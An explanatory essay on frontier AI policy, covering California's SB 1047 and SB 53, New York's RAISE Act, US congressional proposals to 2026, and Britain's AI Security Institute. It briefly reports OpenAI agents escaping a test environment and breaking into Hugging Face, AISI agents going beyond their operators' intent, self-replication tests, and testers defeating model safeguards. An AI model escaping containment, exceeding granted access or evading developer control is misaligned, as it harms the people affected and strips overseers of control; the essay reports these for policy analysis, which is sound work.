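Bengio and Hinton made their case with Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They called the bill the "bare minimum" because companies would assess their own risks and wouldn't need permission to train or release a model. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but they thought catastrophe was probable enough to justify compulsory testing and that some dangers could arrive within years.

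The best-known attack on the bill was a Fortune essay by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Li (2024) argued that developers can't predict every use of their models and would become defensive if they were liable for misuse. She also thought the shutdown requirement would devastate open models, which anyone can download and modify, and much of the university research that depends on them. Li complained that the bill ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes, but she did not argue that catastrophe was unlikely.

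Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, opposed any regulation of AI models. Ng wrote in TIME that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, so lawmakers should regulate the blender and the bomb, not the motor. He wanted the state to pay for research into AI's harms and then target the harmful applications.

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, disputed the danger itself. According to VentureBeat, he said many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, because they were inexperienced and underestimated how hard the next steps would be. Those he criticized included more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies who had signed a letter supporting the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that in July he had also endorsed Ng's argument and written that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI".

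### What they disagreed about

Some of the dispute was about wording and can be settled by reading the bill. The shutdown duty in the final text covers only models and copies that the developer controls, so it would not have let Meta delete a model from a student's laptop. Bengio (2024) pointed out this exception in a reply to Li. On liability, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies for overselling their products, similarly wrote that the bill required developers only to take reasonable precautions against a few very severe harms, not to predict every use. But the critics did improve the text. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng had called an early version's "hazardous capability" category unreasonable because it could make developers liable for misuse they had no way to prevent. Legislators dropped the term from the final bill and also removed a threat of prison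 for perjury.

Bengio disagreed with Li and Ng about whether the most capable models should be open, and agreeing on every technical fact might not have settled the question. Developers had to take reasonable care over modified copies of their models too, and nobody knew how to stop a user from retraining an open model to remove its safeguards. Bengio accepted that compliance would be demanding for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, and thought it should be, because a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Li and Ng saw the same burden as a threat to research and competition.

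Ng's argument is persuasive for ordinary products, but Europe had already tried regulating AI by its uses and had to add a chapter on models after ChatGPT. AI agents also pursue tasks by themselves, which motors don't do.

LeCun disagreed with Hinton and Bengio about the size and timing of the risk, and surveys of the field show the same split. The employees LeCun called naïve have been more accurate than he has about the pace of progress. The time horizons METR measures have lengthened quickly since 2024. This weakens the argument that regulation could wait because capable systems were far off, though it doesn't prove that catastrophe is likely.

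Scientists in both camps had connections to parties with an interest in the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hard against it and had recently invested in Li's company, World Labs. Lovely notes that Li's essay did not mention the investment. Meta, which employed LeCun, also opposed the bill. Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's reply. These connections do not make anyone's argument wrong. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

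### How the dispute reached the governor

Politicians on each side could cite eminent scientists. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, and that Nancy Pelosi, a former speaker of the House, sided with Li and called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed." A letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats cited research suggesting that sudden leaps in language models' abilities were a statistical illusion.

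In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's supporters that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and that it might have to act without Congress. He gave three main reasons for refusing to sign:

- A law that covered only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.
- The bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, so it applied strict standards even to basic functions.
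- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI's capabilities were heading.

The second reason is close to Ng's argument, and the third favours those who wanted more evidence before regulating. DeepSeek's V3 supported the first reason when it came out less than three months later. It rivalled much more expensive models but used about a thirtieth of the computation needed for SB 1047 to apply.

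The scientists' dispute probably gave Newsom a respectable reason to veto the bill, but it is hard to say how much the dispute changed his mind. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, and Newsom began his argument in the veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The legislature had heard many of the same arguments and passed the bill anyway.

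### Trust but verify

Newsom asked three experts to propose a better approach. One was Li, who had opposed the bill (Fortune, 2024). The others were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Reviewers of their draft included Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result, published in June 2025. It took no position on any bill but set out principles under the heading "trust but verify". On this view, governments can rely on companies' expertise if companies have to publish what they are doing and others can check it. The report recommended whistleblower protections, outside assessments, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. It also recommended thresholds that officials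 could revise or replace as the technology changed.

The report was closer to Hinton and Bengio than to Ng on how much evidence a government needs before it acts. It counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies as evidence, so a government would not have to wait until someone was hurt. It noted experts' disagreement about the probability of severe and irreversible harm but did not try to resolve it. Disclosure is easier to agree on when experts are divided, because people who expect catastrophe and people who doubt it can both want to know the results of the companies' tests.

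### SB 53 next to SB 1047

Wiener wrote the new bill around these recommendations. The state senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. The table compares it with the bill Newsom vetoed, using the text of the new bill in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

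| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies covered | All developers of such models | All, but most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Before release | Test the model, and don't release it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a summary of the risk assessments |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow a plan that meets a standard of reasonable care | Publish and follow a plan, with the company setting the standard |
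| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The biggest change is that SB 53 allows a company to release a model even if it finds an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, which SB 1047 would have prohibited. The company must disclose its assessment and follow its own framework, but it can weaken that framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

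Fines are much smaller under SB 53. For a model that cost $1 billion in computation, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But SB 1047's fines would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 lets the attorney general fine a large company for failing to publish a report or for breaking its own rules, which is easier to prove.

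A start-up with little revenue faces no fines, even if it has raised a billion dollars and trained one of the world's most capable models. It must still publish basic information and report serious incidents. The exemption partly addresses Li's concern about small developers, but it depends on a company's revenue, not on how dangerous its models are.

SB 53 improves on the earlier bill in some ways. It counts computation used to refine a model after the initial training, a stage on which companies now spend heavily. SB 53 therefore covers a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations of initial training and another 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, while SB 1047 might not have. The new law also lists a model's evasion of its developer's control as a source of catastrophic risk. Large companies must explain how they manage the risk that a model circumvents oversight while they use it internally, and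 must send the state summaries of those risks, by default every three months.

SB 53 does little to address Newsom's objections to SB 1047. It keeps the computation threshold that he said might create a false sense of security, and its duties still don't depend on whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. He had called adaptability critical, but under SB 53 the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the legislature each year, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the threshold. Of his reasons for the veto, the new law clearly addressed only the lack of an expert study.

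### New York's RAISE Act

As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to adopt a written safety protocol before deploying a frontier model, according to the New York State Senate. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as California's SB 1047 would have done.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, while the federal government was trying to override state AI laws. The legislature's leaders had agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. These removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gave oversight to a new office in its financial regulator. The amended act was due to take effect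 in January 2027.

### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, seven months before the EU could fine the makers of general-purpose models. Its most visible effect is that large developers must now publish safety frameworks. Many already did so voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in the law, so the main change is that their promises are binding until they revise the frameworks. A company can be fined if it says outside experts will test its models and then skips the tests.

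Incident reports and the summaries of internal risks are confidential, and the state's first anonymised account of incidents isn't due until 2027. The public therefore can't yet tell how many incidents companies reported in 2026, or whether they reported all they should have. Secrecy is sensible for details that would help an attacker, but it leaves scientists without the evidence that, according to the expert report, disclosure could provide.

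SB 53 may also miss some of the most important incidents. Nobody was killed or injured when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, so the law would require a report of such an event only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception would also have to materially raise the risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, including autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of a company's controls, if these demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that this definition excluded the break-in.

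### Whether the year's delay helped

The delay was shorter than it looks, because SB 1047's audits and main fines were not due to start until January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Its safety duties would probably have begun in January 2025. In the year between, no AI system is known to have caused a catastrophe of the kind the bill described.

In the year after the veto of SB 1047, California gained clearer rules on internal use, an expert report that people on both sides could accept, and a law the governor would sign. But that law, SB 53, dropped the earlier bill's audits, its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and most of its financial penalties. The delay did not make these cuts necessary, since the expert report had recommended stronger outside assessment. SB 53 is a reasonable start for someone who mainly wants better information about AI, but for anyone who shares Hinton's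 and Bengio's estimate of the danger, it is weaker than SB 1047, which the two already considered the minimum.

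## The United States Congress and White House, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI, but the US Congress had not, even though the leading AI companies are American. Members of Congress had held hearings on the subject since 2023 and introduced several detailed bills. They lacked some of the expertise they needed, but disagreement held them back more, especially over whether federal rules should override state laws and whether the companies needed binding rules at all.

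### Hearings and an executive order

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most capable models. That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine private "insight forums" with more than 150 executives, researchers and campaigners. They led to a policy "roadmap" in May 2024, which recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI research and left committees to write the laws. In December 2024, five senators introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office, which would have overseen frontier models and the chips and cloud services behind them. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

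President Joe Biden moved faster. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. On October 30, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared, Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report safety test results for any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later used. But a president can cancel an executive order at any time, and Donald Trump revoked this one less than fifteen months later, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

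### The fight over state laws

For most of 2025, Republican leaders in Washington put more effort into stopping state AI rules than into writing federal ones. In May the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban. An attempt to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill failed that autumn. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from them. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

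The ten-year ban came with no federal safety rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that included such rules. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years but let states regulate how people use the models. On July 23 the two introduced the draft's frontier AI provisions as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress.

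The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. A summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026) lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident and doesn't say that anyone has to be hurt, so the break-in at Hugging Face would be more likely to count as reportable than it is under SB 53. In exchange, the bill would displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It also leaves out the June draft's whistleblower protections, which *Congress moves at tech pace* considered the best part of that draft.

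### Proposals after the September warnings

When AI company employees warned of extinction in September 2026, many members of Congress called for action but had no common plan. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reported divisions within the parties as well as between them. By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026). The main safety proposals that autumn differed over who should be in charge.

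| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Main requirements or powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | A new under secretary of commerce | Public safety frameworks, independent audits, incident reports |
| Draft by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Not settled | A duty to design against catastrophic risks, and a power to block releases |
| Bill by Senators Warner and Schatz | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Enforceable standards, and access to models 45 days before release |
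| Bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | The Energy Department | Government tests for dangers such as loss of control |
| Bill by Representatives Lieu and Moran | The Homeland Security Department | A "kill switch" in powerful models, and a power to order shutdowns |
| Outline by Senator Cantwell | The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department | Federal standards, continuous testing, independent audits |

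The Senate draft had the most influential backers: Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. It would have let the government block the release of unsafe models, and a company could have challenged that decision in federal court. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that the negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said his committee could not take up the bill until the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

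That same day, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz objected, saying the bill gave the new board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". The bill was too new to have a number, so Warner probably made the request more to put the opposition on record than because he expected to win.

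### The accord and the election

Also on September 29, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Its joint commitment makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and adds that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". On December 3, Reuters reported the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

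The accord goes further than the promises of July 2023, because those included no outside auditors. But it is still soft law, and no regulator can fine a company for leaving it. In three years the White House had gone from voluntary promises to a binding reporting duty and then back to voluntary promises.

In November 2026 the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, which they take over in January 2027. AI safety then became an issue in Chris Van Hollen's challenge to Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

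### Whether Congress knew too little

Congress used to have its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports for members over 23 years, on subjects from nuclear war to genetic engineering. The office had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year when Congress closed it in 1995. House Republicans also cut committee staff by about a third that year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has had a technology assessment team since 2019, which partly fills the gap.

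Low pay makes it difficult for Congress to keep staff who understand AI. The campaign group Issue One calculated that 13% of congressional staff in Washington earned less than a living wage of $42,610 in 2020. The House set a minimum salary of $45,000 in 2022, but a machine learning engineer can earn several times as much at a technology company.

Members of Congress learn a lot from the companies they might regulate. Schumer's first forum had 22 guests, including the chief executives of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and senators could question them only in writing. In a survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, one respondent complained of dependence on industry voices and "no independent capacity for evaluation" (*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026).

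These weaknesses are a poor explanation for the lack of a federal law. Three state legislatures with far fewer staff than Congress passed laws of their own, and by 2026 Congress had several bills to choose from, including a 269-page draft. A first law that made companies publish their plans and report accidents would need little technical knowledge, while one that set a pass mark for dangerous abilities would need a great deal. For the second kind of law, the lack of independent experts probably contributes to the dispute over who should do the testing.

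### Committees, votes and money

AI falls under many committees. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*), and the rival bills would give the work to three departments, which answer to different committees. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Hickenlooper later proposed one too. Van Hollen prefers a joint committee of both houses. But in the Senate, one committee had the most important bill and its chairman was helping to write it, so overlapping committees can't have been the main problem there.

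Senate rules are a bigger obstacle. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Hickenlooper's letter says the Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes, including at least eleven Republicans, as well as two thirds of the House. Still, the Senate has far exceeded 60 votes before, voting 99 to 1 against the state-law ban and 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act.

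The number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 458 in 2023 to 648 in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour stronger regulation.

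It is hard to say how much influence this money bought. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite a report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Weeks later, Trump signed an accord that included no regulator, but he had opposed new rules long before the call. According to the newsletter Transformer, the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. Those results make money alone less likely to stop a bill in 2027.

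Republican leaders cite fear of losing to China when they explain their position. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". Cruz gave the same reason for objecting to Warner's bill.

Of these explanations, the evidence best supports disagreement over what the law should do. The leaders who controlled the agenda said they didn't want binding rules, or wanted different ones. Johnson told reporters that AI companies "can self-regulate", and Trump called the warnings a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Competition with China was one of their main arguments. Senate procedure then let a few opponents prevent a vote, and the shortage of experts made the remaining disputes harder to settle.

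### Why preemption blocks a compromise

Each new state law makes a federal deal on preemption harder to reach. In such a deal, Republicans would get one national standard and Democrats would get binding safety rules. Suppose the strength of safety rules runs from 0 to 10. When no state has any rules, a Democrat who wants stronger ones should accept a federal law at 2. Once state laws are at 4 and the federal law would replace them, the same Democrat should reject anything below 4. If Republicans will go no higher than 3, the two sides can't agree.

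Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preempting state laws if the federal standard is too weak. State laws give companies that dislike following several sets of rules more reason to accept a strong federal one. Cruz has said that a federal standard must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. This pressure has led to negotiations, but so far no agreement.

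### The case against new federal rules

Johnson and Trump want some laws to apply to AI companies. Trump said in September that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over them. Johnson thinks that warnings of extinction are overstated and that companies worried about their own products can slow down without being told to. He and Trump both argue that a national slowdown would give China the lead. If so, a slowdown might make the world less safe, because a rival government would have the most powerful systems.

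Other opponents object to how Congress would regulate. Cruz warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* that a federal law could help consumers and industry only if it replaces state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, worries about the burden on smaller developers and praised the bill because it covers only a handful of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

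Trump is right that the government already has some power. In June 2026, the Commerce Department invoked export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its latest models, as Ramzanali and Lenhart describe, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. But both restrictions ended within weeks after informal talks, and companies can't easily plan around rules that depend on private conversations. Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, legal scholars whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

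Johnson's claim that companies can slow down whenever they like is less convincing, given the pressure from competitors and the antitrust risk that company insiders describe.

The China argument is stronger against a moratorium than against the bills in the table, none of which would stop AI development. Warner's bill would give the government a model 45 days before release. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 129 days, they would grow about 27% in that time (2^(45/129) ≈ 1.27). A Chinese rival that released its models without waiting would gain a real but modest advantage, and a company could keep training its next model while it waited.

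Some executives have suggested a compromise in which an industry body would write and enforce the rules. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, and Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version could help carry out a statute, but without a statute it would have much less authority than FINRA.

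### What policymakers and advisers believe

Many people who advise on national security take the long-run risks seriously. IST surveyed 111 of them between April 30 and July 15, 2026, including former under secretaries, retired generals and people from both Congress and the executive branch. The median respondent's best guess was that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2032. A third expected that within ten years some AI would be operating beyond human control, with no way to regain control. 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050.

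IST also asked respondents to compare the chance of an AI catastrophe with the highest chance they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. Sixty-one percent said the chance already met or exceeded their limit. If everyone answered both questions about the same kind of catastrophe, at least 21% put the chance below 5% and still considered it at or above their limit. These respondents have a professional interest in competition with China, so the result suggests that some people who worry about losing that competition do not share Johnson's priorities.

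The sample was small, and IST chose people with experience of the subject, so the results don't represent policymakers in general. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, supported the survey. Some later descriptions overstated the results. In Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the report's lead author says that respondents were "very confident" AI would escape human control within ten years, although only 33% expected it. But the answers may understate concern today, because the survey closed just before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

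The Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* reports that only 5% thought regulators, courts and other domestic institutions would keep up with AI. More than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. The summary gives no response rate. The answers are forecasts, so they don't show whether the experts think slow regulation is wise or alarming.

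Neither survey shows what members of Congress believe. Their public statements range from Hickenlooper's proposal to ban recursive self-improvement to Johnson's view that the warnings are overstated. In the IST survey, 93% of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions favoured mandatory rules on AI's cybersecurity risks, but IST notes that such private agreement has led to few public calls for regulation.

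### What the public wants

Americans were more worried about AI than their leaders were in autumn 2026. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought its pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

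About three quarters of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Two thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party would do better. A September poll, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

These polls don't show that voters want any particular bill. Someone can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or electricity prices and have no opinion about safety audits. People may also care about AI without basing their vote on it. Transformer judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes in November outside some local races and ballot measures. A Republican leader could therefore oppose a popular idea without much fear of losing a seat over it.

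### The wait after a law passes

Even if Congress passed a law in 2027, companies might not have to follow detailed rules for years, because an agency would first have to write them. The White House can take up to 90 days to review an important draft rule, and the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment. The White House can then review the final version for another 90 days, and major rules normally take effect after another 60 days. Together these steps can take 300 days, not counting the time officials spend writing the rule and answering comments.

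In practice it usually takes longer. The Government Accountability Office examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average. The advocacy group Public Citizen later calculated an average of 2.4 years for rules with large economic effects. After Biden's executive order on AI, the Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose a rule that would have made the reporting duty permanent, and had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

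The FRONTIER Act is meant to speed this up by giving the new under secretary 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including rules on safety frameworks and on licensing auditors. Agencies often miss such deadlines. Three years after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms in 2010, agencies had missed 172 of the 279 rulemaking deadlines that had come due, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If the time horizons METR measures keep doubling every 129 days, they will grow 2.6-fold in 180 days but about 110-fold in 2.4 years.

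Preemption makes this delay more serious. If the bill's three-year override of state laws began at signing and the federal rules took 2.4 years, developers would spend about 29 of those 36 months without the state rules or the full federal ones. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal rules were ready. It could also write more of the duties into the statute, as California did with SB 53, which took effect three months after the governor signed it, but then only legislators could change those duties as the technology changes.

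## Governments that moved quickly: Britain's testing institute and China's generative AI rules

Britain and China both responded to ChatGPT within a year of its release, while Congress still had no frontier AI law after four years. Britain hired people who could test the most capable models, and China wrote binding rules for chatbots. Both cases count against the claim that governments can't keep up with AI, but Britain hasn't passed the frontier AI law it promised in 2024, and China's rules are mainly about what chatbots tell people.

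| Date | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | | Agencies issue rules on synthetic content, five days before ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | Government announces an AI taskforce | Regulator publishes draft rules on generative AI |
| August 2023 | | Final rules take effect |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit; AI Safety Institute opens | |
| July 2024 | Government promises a frontier AI law | |
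| September 2024 | | Voluntary framework mentions loss of control |
| December 2026 | Business secretary rejects such a law | |

### Building the institute

The British taskforce started with £100 million and almost no experts. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had recently published an essay warning about a race to "God-like AI". Hogarth reported that the department responsible for it employed one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. He recruited others from universities and AI companies, and brought in outside groups, including the one that became METR.

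That November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. More than 25 governments signed its declaration, including those of the United States and China, according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*. The taskforce, which the government had announced a little over six months earlier, became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, conceded that some of the risks were contentious but quoted I. J. Good, who had described the idea of an intelligence explosion, as saying that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

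By October 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical specialists, while the European unit that enforces the AI Act's rules on models had started work with 36 people. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, defended this emphasis on expertise in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He pointed out that Britain's early laws against child labour achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four factory inspectors. That is a good argument for hiring experts early, but the inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission, and AISI has no such power over AI companies.

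### What AISI has measured

AISI tests whether models have dangerous abilities and whether their safeguards work. Some of its tests cover the steps a model would need to take to copy itself to other computers, such as renting a server. AISI wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the best success rates on these tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Its testers had also found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, although this took longer with some newer models.

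Like METR, AISI measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, but its tasks involve cyberattacks and defence. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that, according to AISI, this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well above the trend. At that rate, the length would grow about 28-fold in two years (2^(24/5)).

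AISI also had an accident in the summer of 2026, when its agents, which had internet access by design, went beyond what their operators intended. AISI stopped the work, investigated and published the results.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The minister said that the team worked on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, not on free speech or bias (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). The change came days after JD Vance attacked AI regulation in Paris, and it looked to some people like a concession to Washington. If so, the concession was mostly in the name, because AISI kept studying how models might evade human control, and it supports a fund of up to £27 million for alignment research, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

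In November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI that builds better AI (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. The directors were highly uncertain but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Few governments have their own adviser that could base such a letter on first-hand testing.

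### Access without a legal right

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not given it early access, despite an agreement at Bletchley, and asked the government to name any that had refused, according to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*. Access seems to have improved since. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said AISI had tested more than 30 models. But the public can't tell which companies refuse. When an MP asked which of four American companies had provided their latest models before release, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing.

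Even when AISI gets access, the company decides what to do about the results. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed the tests. The release may have been reasonable, since a ban on models whose safeguards experts can defeat would have blocked every model AISI had tested by late 2025. But nobody outside Anthropic had the authority to decide whether these weaknesses were too serious for release.

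The government accepts the principle behind this complaint. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that Britain "cannot rely solely on" AI companies to assess and manage their own risks. Yet AISI relies on those companies for the models it tests, and a company that disliked its findings could withhold its next model. This gives AISI a reason to avoid annoying the companies, though none of this evidence shows that it has softened a result.

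MPs have also had some trouble getting access to AISI. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request for a meeting had not been confirmed after almost two months.

### The missing bill

In July 2024 a new Labour government said it would seek to pass laws governing the developers of the most powerful models. UKTN's *King's Speech* (2024) noted that this was not yet a firm commitment to a bill. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, ministers planned to make the companies' voluntary promises binding and to give AISI more independence from the government. The law would have been modest, since the companies had already made the promises and AISI already existed.

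The government never introduced it. In May 2026 ministers announced 37 bills for the new session of Parliament, but none was an AI bill. One of them would let companies test new AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). Officials had come to prefer regulating most AI at the point of use, as Andrew Ng had argued for in California.

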